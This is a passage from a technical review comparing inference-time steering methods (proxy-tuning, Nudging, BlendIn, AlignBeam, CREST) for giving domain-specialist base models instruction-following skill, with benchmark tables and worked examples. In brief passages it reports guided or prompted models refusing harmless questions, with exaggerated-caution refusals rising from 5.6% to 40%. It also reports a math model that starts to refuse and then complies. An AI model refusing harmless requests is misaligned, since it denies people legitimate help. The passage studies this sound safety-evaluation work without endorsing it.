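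The specialist target is Llemma-34B in the first two columns and Meditron-70B in the third. The matched pair beat the general pair on all three tests. The general pair still doubled the mathematics model's score on GSM and more than tripled it on MATH, but it lowered the medical model's average by 2.4 points.

GSM gives the best evidence for the second view. With the general pair, Llemma-34B solved 60 of the 200 problems, nine fewer than the tuned Llama-2-7B solved by itself. That difference could be chance, but the large mathematics model clearly added nothing to a general model a fifth of its size. With the matched pair, Llemma-34B solved 117, and a gain of 57 is far too large to be chance. The general pair brought Llama-2-70B to 52.5, so it wasn't simply too weak to help a large model.

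The MATH results are evidence against this view. The general pair gained 14.6 points and the matched pair 17.4, a difference of 21 problems out of 750. If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.1 points, so the matched pair's lead may be due to chance. Llemma-34B with the general pair also scored nearly three times as high as the tuned Llama-2-7B and more than three times as high as Llemma-34B alone. Presumably Llemma-34B had already learned a good deal of mathematics and the general pair got it to write this out as an answer, as the first view predicts.

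Shen and colleagues conclude that proxy-tuning performs well only when all three models have had the same mix of domain training. That claim is too strong given their own MATH result and the later experiment in which a small OLMo 2 pair more than doubled Llama-3.1-8B's exam score despite different training data. Their scores give much better support to the milder claim, made elsewhere in the paper, that the method "works best" under these conditions.

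### Where the biomedical score fell

The BioASQ average combines scores on four kinds of question. Factoid questions (93 in the test) ask for a single name or number. List questions (61) ask for several and are scored by F1, which penalizes missing and wrong items. Yes-or-no questions (81) are scored by accuracy. Summary questions (75) ask for a paragraph and are scored by ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences the answer shares with a reference answer.

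| System | Factoid | List | Yes/no | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-70B, untuned | 17.2 | 16.1 | 80.2 | 21.1 |
| Meditron-70B with general pair | 26.9 | 10.7 | 80.2 | 7.3 |
| Meditron-70B with matched pair | 26.9 | 23.5 | 82.7 | 11.0 |
| Llama-2-70B with general pair | 29.0 | 16.8 | 85.2 | 21.3 |

(The matched pair's four scores average 36.0, slightly more than the 35.6 that the paper prints.)

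The general pair did no visible damage to Meditron-70B's short factual answers. It raised the factoid score from 16 correct answers to 25, the same as the matched pair, and left yes-or-no accuracy unchanged. The losses were in lists and summaries. Without the summaries, the general pair would have raised the average from 37.8 to 39.3, and the matched pair to 44.4. A low ROUGE-2 score can mean that an answer is much shorter than the reference or worded differently, so the drop in that score doesn't show that the medicine was wrong. For a hospital worried about corrupted facts, these scores are more reassuring than the average suggests, although 93 factoid questions is a small sample.

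The last row of the table comes close to isolating the effect of drift, since Meditron-70B began as Llama-2-70B. With the general pair, the average was 38.1 on the original model and 31.3 on the medical one. About half of that gap came from summaries, but the medical model was behind on every kind of question. The medical model didn't catch up even with the matched pair. A team that cared only about BioASQ would have done better to steer Llama-2-70B instead of Meditron-70B.

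### Why a general pair might fall short

Shen and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption behind proxy-tuning, which is that tuning would change the large target in the same way as it changed the small model. A little algebra shows where drift could break this assumption. Take one small model in four versions: $s_{00}$ for the logits of the general base, $s_{01}$ for the same model after tuning, $s_{10}$ for the model after domain training, and $s_{11}$ after both. A domain-trained target needs the effect of tuning on a domain-trained model, which is $s_{11}-s_{10}$. The general pair supplies the effect of tuning on a general model, $s_{01}-s_{00}$. The error is

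$$
E = (s_{11}-s_{10}) - (s_{01}-s_{00}).
$$

Statisticians call such a quantity an interaction. It is zero if domain training and tuning each add a fixed amount to the logits, regardless of the other. A matched pair removes this error, but not the error from using models smaller than the target.

The made-up drug question gives a sense of its size. The general shift left the medical target answering "Yes" only 49% of the time. Suppose a small medical model starts with the target's probabilities (5% for "Yes", 80% for "Background"), and tuning brings it to those of the general chat model (80% and 10%). Tuning then multiplies the odds of "Yes" over "Background" by 128 in the small medical model, but by only 16 in the small general model. The general shift is therefore too weak by a factor of 8, the same factor by which medical training had lowered those odds. The matched shift would make the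 target answer "Yes" 80% of the time.

In this example, tuning determines where the model ends up, so the shift has to undo any earlier drift. A general pair can't supply that correction because neither of its models has drifted. But a shift that undid all of the drift would also remove the medical knowledge. The hospital wants a shift that cancels the target's habit of writing abstracts but keeps its preference for the right drug. A matched pair can provide such a shift if tuning changes the small medical model's habits but not its facts.

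If that is how tuning works, a general pair should cause more trouble with the form of an answer than with facts, and the BioASQ scores fit this fairly well. This account is only an interpretation of those scores, since Shen and colleagues didn't compare the models' logits. The matched pair also roughly halved the summary score, which shouldn't happen if the interaction is the main source of error. One possible reason is that the two Meditron models drifted by different amounts, since larger models drifted less in the experiments by Doll and colleagues. The account also doesn't explain by itself why the general pair did so much better on MATH than on GSM. One guess is that competition solutions resemble the mathematical text Llemma was already trained on, so tuning had little drift to undo, whereas GSM solutions are in everyday English.

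### How large the interaction is

Research on ordinary instruction tuning suggests that the interaction may be modest for many purposes. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) measured how much earlier knowledge models lose and gain when they learn to follow instructions. It tested general models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and Qwen2.5-Coder, which had further pretraining on code. Losses were moderate, and larger models lost less and gained more, with or without the extra pretraining. Evidently, tuning doesn't affect a model with further pretraining in a wholly different way. But these results count answers to benchmark questions, and two models can lose similar amounts of knowledge while their logits change in quite different ways.

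*Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) took the weight difference between the instruction-tuned and base versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 models and added it to base models that had undergone continued pretraining. These models could then follow instructions without any tuning of their own. A change learned on a general model thus transferred to one that had drifted, which seems to support the first view. However, adding weights is more flexible than adding logits. The combined network processes the medical text using both its domain training and its tuning, so the tuning can affect its logits differently than it affects a general model's. In proxy-tuning, the small pair computes the shift separately, so nothing the target has learned can alter it.

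*Proxy OPD* (2026) offers a way to check whether shifts are compatible before combining them. It trained separate small models for mathematics, code and instruction following, then jointly transferred what they had learned to one target. It measured agreement between the small models by giving each one the others' responses and comparing their predictions. Agreement on the sampled tokens was 0.936 between mathematics and code, but only about 0.78 between instruction following and either of them. Compared with transferring each alone, the joint transfer improved mathematics and code but worsened instruction following.

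This is a correlation across three domains, and it concerns conflicts between shifts rather than between a shift and a drifted target. A similar check would still be useful to the hospital, which could compute the general pair's shift and the matched pair's shift on a few hundred medical responses and see at which tokens they differ. Ouyang and colleagues found the link between similar shifts and better transfer with this kind of measurement on 50 mathematics solutions, but their models did not differ in domain training, so the equivalent figure for medicine is unknown.

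### Fit or skill

The matched pair may have produced better results partly because its tuned model was better at the task. Tuned Llemma-7B alone scores 43.5 on GSM and 23.5 on MATH, against 34.5 and 7.6 for tuned Llama-2-7B. Applying the matched pair to Llemma-34B gave 23.7 on MATH, so the large target added only 0.2 points to the score of tuned Llemma-7B. On GSM it added 15 points, which is better evidence that the three models combined well.

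Applying the Llemma-7B pair to Llama-2-70B, which has not had the mathematical training, would help separate the two explanations. The pair should help Llama-2-70B too if its advantage comes from skill, but should help Llemma-34B more if its advantage comes from fit. Shen and colleagues didn't run this combination. They also didn't report results for Llemma-34B or Meditron-70B after direct tuning, so the matched pair's results can't be expressed as a share of what direct tuning would have achieved.

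The more serious limitation for the hospital is that the small models in the domain comparison were tuned for specific tasks rather than for chat. A small model tuned on GSM learns to solve word problems, and its shift includes its arithmetic mistakes as well as its tendency to give an answer. A chat model's shift probably contains less task-specific content, so a domain mismatch might do less damage, but it might also do more, because a chat model learns many behaviors that have to work together. Shen and colleagues did test broad instruction following, with small models tuned on 326,115 examples. The general pair raised Llama-2-70B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 11.6% to 72.3%, not far above the small tuned model's 69.3%. But they ran this test only on general targets, so the comparison doesn't cover broad alignment and drift together.

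The models also date from 2023, and the paper does not sweep the shift strength for proxy-tuning. A higher strength might have fixed the general pair's poor result on GSM if its shift was in the right direction but too weak.

### Co-LLM's alternative

Co-LLM avoids the mismatch by not taking a difference at all. A small tuned model writes the response and hands over to the large specialist for particular tokens, so each token comes from one model or the other. A linear classifier on the small model's last hidden state estimates the probability $q_t$ that the large model should write the next token. Training maximizes the probability of the reference answers under the mixture

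$$
P(x_t) = (1-q_t)\,P_{\text{small}}(x_t) + q_t\,P_{\text{large}}(x_t).
$$

No one has to label which tokens the large specialist model should write, because training raises $q_t$ whenever that model gives the correct next token a higher probability than the small model does. The researchers first train the classifier on tokens where the large model's top choice is right and the small model's is wrong. They then train the classifier and the small model together, keeping the large model's weights fixed. When answering a question, the system hands over to the large model whenever $q_t$ exceeds a threshold chosen on a small validation set for each task.

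| Large model | GSM | MATH | BioASQ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B or Meditron-7B | 40.0 (10%) | 17.2 (90%) | 31.4 (50%) |
| Llemma-34B or Meditron-70B | 43.5 (30%) | 24.5 (80%) | 35.6 (50%) |
| Llama-2-70B | 45.0 (10%) | 15.1 (60%) | 36.5 (20%) |

Llama-2-7B is the writer throughout, and the percentages give the approximate share of tokens that the other model generated. On specialist targets, Co-LLM beat proxy-tuning with the general pair on all three tests. It roughly equalled proxy-tuning with the matched pair on MATH and BioASQ but scored 15 points lower on GSM. On the general Llama-2-70B, proxy-tuning with the general pair beat Co-LLM on all three tests. Co-LLM's advantage over the general pair appeared only on the specialist targets, which gives some further support to the second view.

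Learning when to hand over clearly improved the results. With Llama-2-70B as the large model, the full method scored 45.0 on GSM, compared with 40.0 when the handover points were fixed before training and 17.0 when the choice between the two models was random. In one of the paper's examples, the two models together solved a problem that neither solved alone. For $a^3 \cdot a^2$ with $a = 5$, the small model alone answered 125, and Llemma-34B alone produced no useful answer. When Llemma-34B wrote about 40% of the tokens and the small model wrote the rest, they gave the correct answer, 3125.

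Handing over completely is risky because an untuned model can derail the response. In a recipe that Shen and colleagues reproduce, one bad token led to an endless list of chopped herbs. Co-LLM also needs example answers for training, which a hospital may not have. Later work has extended the idea to several specialists. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026), for example, combines experts in mathematics, code and instruction following.

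### The cost of a matched pair

If the target's developers have released a small version with the same domain training, as EPFL's group did with Meditron-7B, creating a matched pair requires only instruction-tuning that version. Shen and colleagues needed about two hours to tune a 7B model on GSM, mostly using four A100 processors. Broad instruction tuning would take much longer, since their general instruction set has more than forty times as many examples, but one machine can still do it.

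If no small version exists, the team has to do the small model's continued pretraining itself. At the speed EPFL's group reported, one pass over Meditron-70B's corpus takes about 1,770 A100-days. If compute grows in proportion to parameters, a 7B model needs a tenth of that, or about three weeks on a machine with eight A100s. Some hospitals can afford this, but the team also needs the corpus, and developers who trained a model on private clinical notes usually can't share them.

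A much shorter run might be enough. If most of the drift comes within 1.9 billion tokens, as it did for Doll and colleagues, the team would need only about 4% of Meditron's corpus and less than a day on the same machine. That figure may not hold for Meditron. But a matched pair may need only the target's tendencies, not all of its knowledge, and a model could well learn those tendencies first. No one seems to have tested how much domain training the small models need.

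Matched small models must also be tuned again for every new target. *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) reuses old clinical models to avoid the cost of repeating domain training for each generation of models. A team with the hardware and data to tune a matched pair could also consider QLoRA on the target itself, although tuning a 7B model is still easier. QLoRA requires the target's weights, so a team that can see only the target's logits would have to tune the small model.

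Such a team could also fit a general pair to the target without any domain pretraining, as Zhang and colleagues did for reasoning. Part of their method trained the small model to prefer the target's correct solutions over its own wrong ones, so that it would stop turning the target's correct answers into wrong ones. They updated only 78 million parameters. They attribute the lower coding score to training only on math problems, so a hospital would need medical questions with checkable answers.

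*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) includes the target in the small model's training. At each step, it takes the difference between the large model's logits and the untrained small model's, multiplies it by 0.8, and adds it to the logits of the small model being trained. It then trains the small model so that the sum gives the right answer. With a drifted target, that difference would include the drift, so the small model could learn to correct for it directly. Too high a weight lets the small model rely on the large one and absorb its errors. The weight at inference should match the one used in training. The method still needs example answers in the domain, and the small model it produces fits only the target it trained with.

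## The view that guidance should reach only some tokens

Proxy-tuning adds the small pair's shift at every token, including those that name the drug and the dose. On the third view, this is the mistake, whichever pair the hospital uses. A general chat model can open, organize and finish an answer, but it has less medical knowledge than Meditron-70B, so it should influence the response only where it is competent. Co-LLM divides the work this way, but it needs example answers to learn when to switch between models. Other methods use a fixed rule and change neither model's weights. They also drop the small base model, so they steer the target with a guidance model's own predictions instead of the difference between two models' predictions.

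The hard part is telling the two kinds of token apart while the target is still writing and nobody knows the right answer.

### Handing over when the target is uncertain

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, use the target model's uncertainty to decide which tokens to guide. They had large aligned models answer questions and counted a position as alignment-related if the aligned model's token was outside the top three predictions of its base version. On GSM8K (called GSM in earlier tables), Llama-2-70B disagreed with its chat version more than 90% of the time when its top token had a probability below 0.1. That probability was below 0.5 at over 80% of the alignment-related positions, but at only 11% of all positions.

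A small chat model can often supply the token that a large chat model would produce. At alignment-related positions in GSM8K answers, Llama-2-70B-chat's top-ranked token was among Llama-2-7B-chat's top three 82.6% of the time. The rate was 65.4% on MMLU, and below 50% on every test for the OLMo family.

Nudging lets the target model write as long as the probability of its top token stays at or above a threshold, which was 0.4 for Llama 2 and 0.3 for the other model families in the main tests. Below that threshold, the guidance model reads the question and the response so far and writes up to 16 tokens. If those tokens complete the answer, Nudging appends them all and stops. Otherwise it keeps only the first word, and the target continues. Fei and colleagues insert whole words because the Llama 2 target tended to turn the token "Sure" into "Surely" and then gave worse answers. Using whole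 words also lets them combine models with different vocabularies.

| Target | Guidance model | Target alone | Guidance model alone | Nudging | Directly tuned target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | Llama-2-7B-chat | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Gemma-2-2B-it | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo-7B | OLMo-1B-instruct | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

These are averages over eleven benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, with no examples in the prompt. In most cases the guidance model generated only about a tenth of the tokens, largely formatting and linking words, and it added about 15% overhead to running the 70B model. Performance improved little with a larger guidance model but a great deal with a larger target model. Gemma-2-27B solved 65.3% of GSM8K problems when guided by Llama-2-7B-chat, which comes from another model family and solves only 25.5% by itself. These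 results fit the idea that the two models do separate jobs.

Prompting can provide part of the gain without a second model. A fixed prompt with three example exchanges raised Llama-2-70B's average to 47.6 and Gemma-2-27B's to 59.8. These gains were 57% and 82% of those from Nudging. The same prompt lowered OLMo-7B's average to 16.2, partly because the model began to refuse harmless questions. For a hospital, a prompt is worth trying first, although it may not help.

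These tests used only general base models as targets, and the rule looks less suitable for a base model that has drifted. In the made-up drug question, the medical target gives "Background" a probability of 0.80. Nudging would treat that as certainty and let the model write its abstract. The base model's uncertainty is a good sign of where alignment matters only if the model has no strong tendencies of its own at those points, and continued pretraining on narrow text creates such tendencies. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that their rule assumes a well-calibrated base model, and suggest adding custom rules or information from the guidance model.

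The effect on facts is mixed. In the earlier example of two medical terms, the target gave the right term a probability of 0.60, and proxy-tuning at the default strength switched the choice to the wrong one. Nudging would keep the right term. But if the right term were the target's first choice with a probability of only 0.35, the general model would choose the word without using the target's probabilities. Nudging therefore preserves facts that the target predicts with high probability and leaves those it predicts with low probability to the general model. The second group probably includes some facts that the target learned from medical pretraining.

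### Weighting the models by confidence

Gan, Li and Luo (2026) found in *To Intervene or Not* that Nudging fails with many pairs of models. They tested nine recent general models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on six benchmarks. Pairs in which the guidance model wrote more of the response tended to score lower, and the correlation was significant on three of the benchmarks. Results were usually poor once the guidance model supplied more than about 20% of the tokens. They suggest that one bad word raises the target model's uncertainty about how to continue, which triggers more guidance. Hard questions could also produce the correlation by making both models uncertain. Limiting the guidance did not help. When they capped it at 15% of tokens, Gemma-2-9B's score on GSM8K with a 1B Llama guide fell from 0.67 to 0.58, so at least some of the lost guidance had been useful.

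Their method, BlendIn, keeps the threshold of 0.4 but mixes the two models' predictions below it. Write $t$ and $g$ for the top probabilities of the target and the guidance model, and $x_G$ for the guidance model's first choice. Then

$$
P(x) = w\,P_G(x) + (1-w)\,P_T(x), \qquad w = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{g}{g+t} + 0.1\,P_T(x_G)\right).
$$

The first part of $w$ gives more weight to the more confident model. The second part adds a little to $w$ if the guidance model's choice is already plausible under the target model. BlendIn then takes the token with the highest mixed probability.

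Whether this protects a medical fact depends on whether the general model is unsure when it is wrong. Suppose the target gives the right term a probability of 0.35 and a common wrong term 0.25. If the guidance model gives the wrong term 0.70 and the right one 0.10, then $w$ is 0.69, and the wrong term ends up at 0.56 and the right one at 0.18. If the guidance model instead gives the wrong term 0.30 and the right one 0.20, then $w$ is 0.49, and the right term ends up barely ahead, at 0.277 to 0.274. How well the general model predicts text in the specialty would measure its competence more directly than its confidence in one word.

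The measured benefit is small. On samples of 100 questions, Gan and colleagues report improvements over Nudging of up to 50%, but the 50% is a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 on a safety test, or five more acceptable responses. On the full test sets, three pairs of models scored the same on GSM8K with either method, and the largest gain on any test was from 0.52 to 0.54, with a margin of error of 0.06. One of the GSM8K scores is also uncertain, because the main results give 0.29 for a Llama-3.1-8B target with a Qwen guide, while a sensitivity test gives 0.12 for what appears to be the same setting.

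BlendIn tested general base models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, so its experiments contain no domain drift, and it did not run proxy-tuning. The more useful result for a hospital is that the guidance model's intervention rate can serve as a warning sign. Before paying for a full evaluation, the hospital could run a guided model on a small sample of clinical questions and count the interventions.

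### Guiding only the opening

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) choose which tokens to guide by position. Their method, AlignBeam, normally guides the first six tokens of a response and leaves the rest to the target model. They want to restore refusals in specialist models that became too compliant during domain fine-tuning, and earlier research had found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response.

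The models have different vocabularies, so AlignBeam passes predictions between them as text. At each guided step, it takes the guidance model's 50 most probable tokens and looks up the text of each in the target's vocabulary. If the text is a single token there, AlignBeam averages the two models' probabilities for it. If the text would take several tokens, which happens for about 12% of them across model families, the default version drops it. AlignBeam then rescales the remaining probabilities. It builds three openings in parallel, the target completes each one, and a small judge model picks the safest response. Every guided token must come from the guidance model's list of 50, so a specialist term outside that list can appear only after the opening.

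The original Nudging and BlendIn experiments used only general target models, but the AlignBeam experiments included three specialist models, all guided by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

| Target | Harmful requests refused, alone | Refused with AlignBeam | Domain accuracy, alone | Domain accuracy with AlignBeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama-3-8B | 40.2 | 91.7 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6 | 94.8 | not tested | not tested |
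| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.2 | 80.6 | 77.0 | 76.6 |

The refusal figures are based on a standard set of 520 requests, and a response counts as a refusal if it contains a stock refusal phrase. The domain tests are GSM8K for the mathematics model and MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, for the medical model.

The mathematics result is good evidence that light guidance at the start can leave a specialist model's skill intact. The medical result is almost worthless as evidence, because 13.1% on a multiple-choice exam is worse than guessing, and a model that scores so low has little accuracy to lose. Chawla and colleagues also changed the settings for the domain tests, using one opening instead of three, no judge, and a prompt that told the guidance model to be permissive. They therefore did not show strong refusals and intact domain accuracy in the same configuration. Guidance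 can also make a model refuse harmless questions. On a test for exaggerated caution, refusals by the general model Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.6% to 40.0%.

Some targets need guidance for more tokens than others. With Llama-3.1-8B, three guided tokens brought refusals on the standard set to 92.7%, and twenty brought them only to 97.3%. Six tokens from the same 3B guide raised refusals from 16.4% to 87.3% in a 70B Llama base model. But after six guided tokens, DeepSeek-Math sometimes began with a refusal and then complied. Chawla and colleagues therefore guided it for twenty tokens, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On longer requests with a disguised purpose, refusals barely rose for most targets.

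The lapse in DeepSeek-Math suggests a risk for the hospital, whose base model, Meditron-70B, has even less training in how to finish an answer. Guidance might get the model to begin with "Yes", but it might then continue with an abstract, because nothing keeps it answering the question once the guidance ends.

### When guidance overrides a specialist's stop

In August 2026, Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, turned to specialist targets and argued that guiding them token by token is unsound in principle. They call a position "domain-hard" if predicting the next token takes specialist knowledge that the guidance model lacks. Formally, let $w_t^*$ be the target's most probable token at step $t$. The position is domain-hard if

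$$
P_G(w_t^* \mid x_{<t}) \ll P_T(w_t^* \mid x_{<t}),
$$

so that the guidance model gives the specialist's choice a far lower probability than the specialist does. They set no numerical cut-off. At such positions, they argue, the guidance model cannot tell a correct specialist answer from a wrong one, so its advice is useless at best. They describe the two models as having complementary expertise: the specialist is better in its domain, the general model is safer, and neither is better at everything. They add that evidence could refute this, if a general model's preferences at domain-hard positions turned out to track which answers were correct.

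However, the formula measures disagreement, and specialist models can differ from general ones because of learned habits as well as knowledge. In the made-up drug question, the medical target gives "Background" a probability of 0.80 and the small chat model gives it 0.10. That position would count as domain-hard, even though the hospital wants the general model to prevail there. The definition makes more sense for the models that Gan and colleagues tested, which had already learned to answer questions.

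Their most striking evidence concerns the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces to end its response. They argue that a specialist model learns in training when a task is complete, while a general chat model may add an explanation or a closing remark. If the guidance model overrides the target at this point, the target keeps writing after a correct answer. They measured this with BlendIn on Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model from Mistral. Automatic scoring of GSM8K takes the last number in a response as the answer, so a correct answer is "buried" if a different number comes last.

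| Guidance model | Responses with an overridden stop | Buried answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 11.5% | 79.0% |
| Ministral-8B (same family) | 23.7% | 16.1% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1% | 16.5% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.4% | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2% | 61.3% | 27.7% |

With Qwen3-8B as the guide, 84.8% of the wrong responses contained the right answer. Mathstral alone also gave wrong responses of this kind, in 11.5% of all its responses, so guidance added 49.8 points. Accuracy fell by 51.3 points, so this increase can account for nearly the whole loss. Mathstral could still do the mathematics. In one example it reached the correct answer of $18, kept writing, and ended on another number. A human reader might well have found the $18, but rambling past the conclusion is still a fault in an assistant, and in a clinical answer the extra text could contradict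 the correct part.

The other guidance models did much less damage, even though Llama and Gemma overrode nearly as many stops as Qwen. The damage evidently depends on what the system writes after an overridden stop, which the rate of overridden stops doesn't predict. Gan and colleagues conclude that choosing a better guidance model is not a reliable remedy, since a team would have to test each combination. They also recorded overridden stops with specialist models in code (64.6% with Llama-3.1-8B, 14.6% with Gemma-2-9B and none with the other two) and medicine (28.4% with Llama, 18.5% with Gemma and none with the others). They report accuracy under guidance only for mathematics, so we don't know how much harm the overridden stops did in medicine.

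Their explanation also leaves a puzzle. At its default setting, BlendIn intervenes only when the specialist's top probability is below 0.4, so it should never override a stop that the specialist is confident about. Perhaps Mathstral was often unsure whether to stop, or perhaps the software mishandled the different end markers that model families use. Mishandled markers could explain why all three guides from other families came out near 99% in mathematics, though they can't be the full explanation, because some guides from other families overrode no stops in code and medicine. The drop to 27.7% is real for this system, but it may be partly due to how the researchers joined the models.

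Whatever the cause, the finding applies less directly to the hospital's model, Meditron-70B, than to Mathstral. Mathstral can end its answers properly because it was trained to answer questions. Meditron-70B is a raw base model without that training, so it needs help with stopping. Nudging deliberately leaves stopping to the general guidance model, through the 16-token look-ahead, which may be an advantage for Meditron-70B.

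### Steering hidden states instead

Gan and colleagues propose CREST, a method that changes the target's hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at every layer, rather than its token predictions. They describe an earlier method, InferAligner (2024), as detecting a harmful query and then shifting the target's hidden states using vectors from an aligned model. InferAligner requires the two models to have matching layers and dimensions, so a 7B model can't steer a 70B one. CREST avoids this restriction by learning a translation between the two models.

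Before use, CREST needs 100 prompts from the domain, half safe and half unsafe. It finds the layer where the guidance model separates the two groups most clearly and picks the layer at the same relative depth in the target. It then fits a matrix $W$ that converts the guidance model's hidden states into the target's. A hundred prompts are very few for a matrix with millions of entries, so the conversion can only be rough. CREST also records how the target's hidden states differ between safe and unsafe prompts once the target has begun to respond.

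For each new question, the target first writes a short opening without any steering, of 15 tokens for code and mathematics and a single token for medicine. CREST uses the recorded difference to score how unsafe this opening looks, and if the score $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the target simply continues. Otherwise CREST calculates a direction in the guidance model's hidden states that leads from the target's opening towards a safe response to the same question. It converts this direction with $W$ and adds it to the target's hidden state $h$ for the next 50 tokens:

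$$
h \leftarrow h + \lambda\,\rho\,W d, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1+e^{-10(s-\tau)}}.
$$

Here $d$ is the safe direction, $\rho$ is the typical size of the target's hidden states, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The strength starts at half its maximum when the score reaches the threshold. After 50 tokens, the target continues without guidance.

The researchers tested three specialist models with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the guide. For Nudging and BlendIn, they used guides from the target model's own family to give those methods a better chance.

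| Field and target | Safety measure | Alone | Nudging | BlendIn | CREST | Change in domain score from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Insecure code (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | +0.01 |
| Mathematics, Mathstral-7B | Appropriate responses | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Medicine, MedGemma-1.5-4B-it | Refusals of unsafe requests | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

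The headline improvement of 22.2% is the fall from 0.18 to 0.14 in code, or about 14 of 351 tasks. In mathematics, CREST's lead over Nudging is about one point, and the medical model had almost no room to improve. These are modest gains on small samples, but CREST added only about 30% to response time in the researchers' tests.

CREST seems to preserve the domain skill shown in the last column mainly by not steering. The domain tests contain ordinary programming, mathematics and medical questions, which CREST is designed to leave alone. When Gan and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.2 for code, so that steering began more readily, the share of programming problems solved fell to 0.05, from 0.228 without steering. Leaving ordinary questions alone is sensible for a safety method, but it doesn't help a hospital that needs guidance on all of them because its base model doesn't answer any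 properly.

Gan and colleagues also claim that CREST doesn't change the probability of stopping at all. This can't be strictly true during the 50 steered tokens, because steering changes the hidden states from which the model calculates its token probabilities. CREST does avoid mixing in another model's predictions, the step that caused trouble for Mathstral. In one variant of the medical test, however, the model ran past its answer into an invented follow-up exchange in six of 466 cases. Gan and colleagues attribute this to how they trimmed the opening text in that variant, but a model can evidently overrun even when no other model's predictions are mixed in.

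All three target models had 4 to 7 billion parameters and could already follow instructions, and the aim was to make them safer. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether guidance can teach a 70B domain-adapted base model to follow instructions.

### A guidance model compared with a logit difference

Gan and colleagues say the failures they found extend to all existing methods that align a model as it generates text. This claim goes beyond their evidence, and there is good reason to doubt it for proxy-tuning. A guidance model passes on all its tendencies, whether they came from alignment or pretraining. But proxy-tuning subtracts the small base model's logits from those of the small aligned model, so any tendency the two share equally cancels out.

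At the default strength, proxy-tuning multiplies the target's odds of stopping by the ratio of the small aligned model's odds to the small base model's. In this made-up case, the specialist has just given a correct answer, and the small aligned model assigns a high probability to continuing. The table gives each model's probability of stopping. The blend weights the target and the small aligned model equally.

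| Source of the urge to continue | Small base | Small aligned | Target | Blend | Proxy-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both small models have it | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Tuning added it | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The blend doesn't use the small base model, so it gives the same result in both rows, where the target would probably keep writing. Proxy-tuning preserves the stop in the first row but not in the second. It therefore need not have the same stopping failure, but it will if tuning made the small model wordier than its base. Chat tuning could have either effect because it teaches a model to end its turn but also rewards full explanations. Reasoning models are a clearer risk because their training encourages them to write at length, as the repetitive output in the ThinkLogit experiments suggests.

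AlignBeam's results provide some evidence that guidance models pass on more than their alignment. When Chawla and colleagues replaced their guide with its untuned base version, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 69.4% of the harmful requests, compared with 94.4% under the aligned guide and 17.5% without guidance. Some of that effect came from having a judge choose among three responses, but the untuned guide presumably contributed too. Proxy-tuning would have subtracted that contribution, which was useful here. Cancelling what two models share isn't always an advantage, because it removes helpful habits along with harmful ones.

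There are few direct comparisons, and none involves a specialist model. The CREST experiments used the target model alone, Nudging and BlendIn as baselines, but not proxy-tuning. Chawla and colleagues tested proxy-tuning, but only on two general base models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which share a vocabulary with the guidance models. They measured safety and exaggerated caution, not accuracy.

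On those tests AlignBeam usually did better. The widest gap on Qwen3-8B-Base was for harmful requests that come with supporting context, where AlignBeam raised the share of safe responses by 25.8 points and proxy-tuning raised it by 4.9. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base the gap depended on the size of the aligned model. With a 0.5B model, AlignBeam reached 79.0% on the same kind of request and proxy-tuning reached 53.2%, but with a 7B model both reached 87.1%. Chawla and colleagues attribute AlignBeam's lead to proxy-tuning subtracting a fixed direction at each token. Standard proxy-tuning recalculates the difference from the text so far at every step, so either the explanation is wrong or they used a different version of the method.

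Fei and colleagues compared accuracy on 200 questions from each of their eleven benchmarks. Nudging averaged 58.0 against 53.2 for proxy-tuning on Llama 2, 70.9 against 61.2 on Gemma 2, and 42.0 against 36.3 on OLMo. However, they restricted proxy-tuning to tokens in the top 100 of all three models. This may have made little difference on general text, but it could be a serious handicap on a drifted target, because a rare medical term may rank near the top of the specialist's list and far down the lists of both small models.

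Whether to use a guidance model or a logit difference is a separate choice from which tokens to steer. A team could add the general pair's shift only for the first few tokens, or only where tuning changed the small model substantially, and leave the target's logits unchanged elsewhere. This would keep the small base model's corrections while protecting most of the specialist's vocabulary. It could also steer the target when it confidently starts an abstract, a case Nudging's threshold would miss. None of these four papers tests applying a logit difference to selected tokens in this way.

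## Evidence from code, clinical text and recent news

No published experiment appears to test the three views directly. Such a test would add the logit shift of a general chat pair to a large base model with extra pretraining on code, medicine or recent text, then score the result on both instruction following and the specialty. Shen and colleagues came closest with Llemma-34B and Meditron-70B, but tuned the small models in that comparison for single tasks. The remaining evidence is indirect. Some researchers have moved general alignment to an updated base model by adding weights instead of logits. Others have used the logit formula in the opposite direction, to give a large general model the skill of a small specialist.

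### Alignment added as weights

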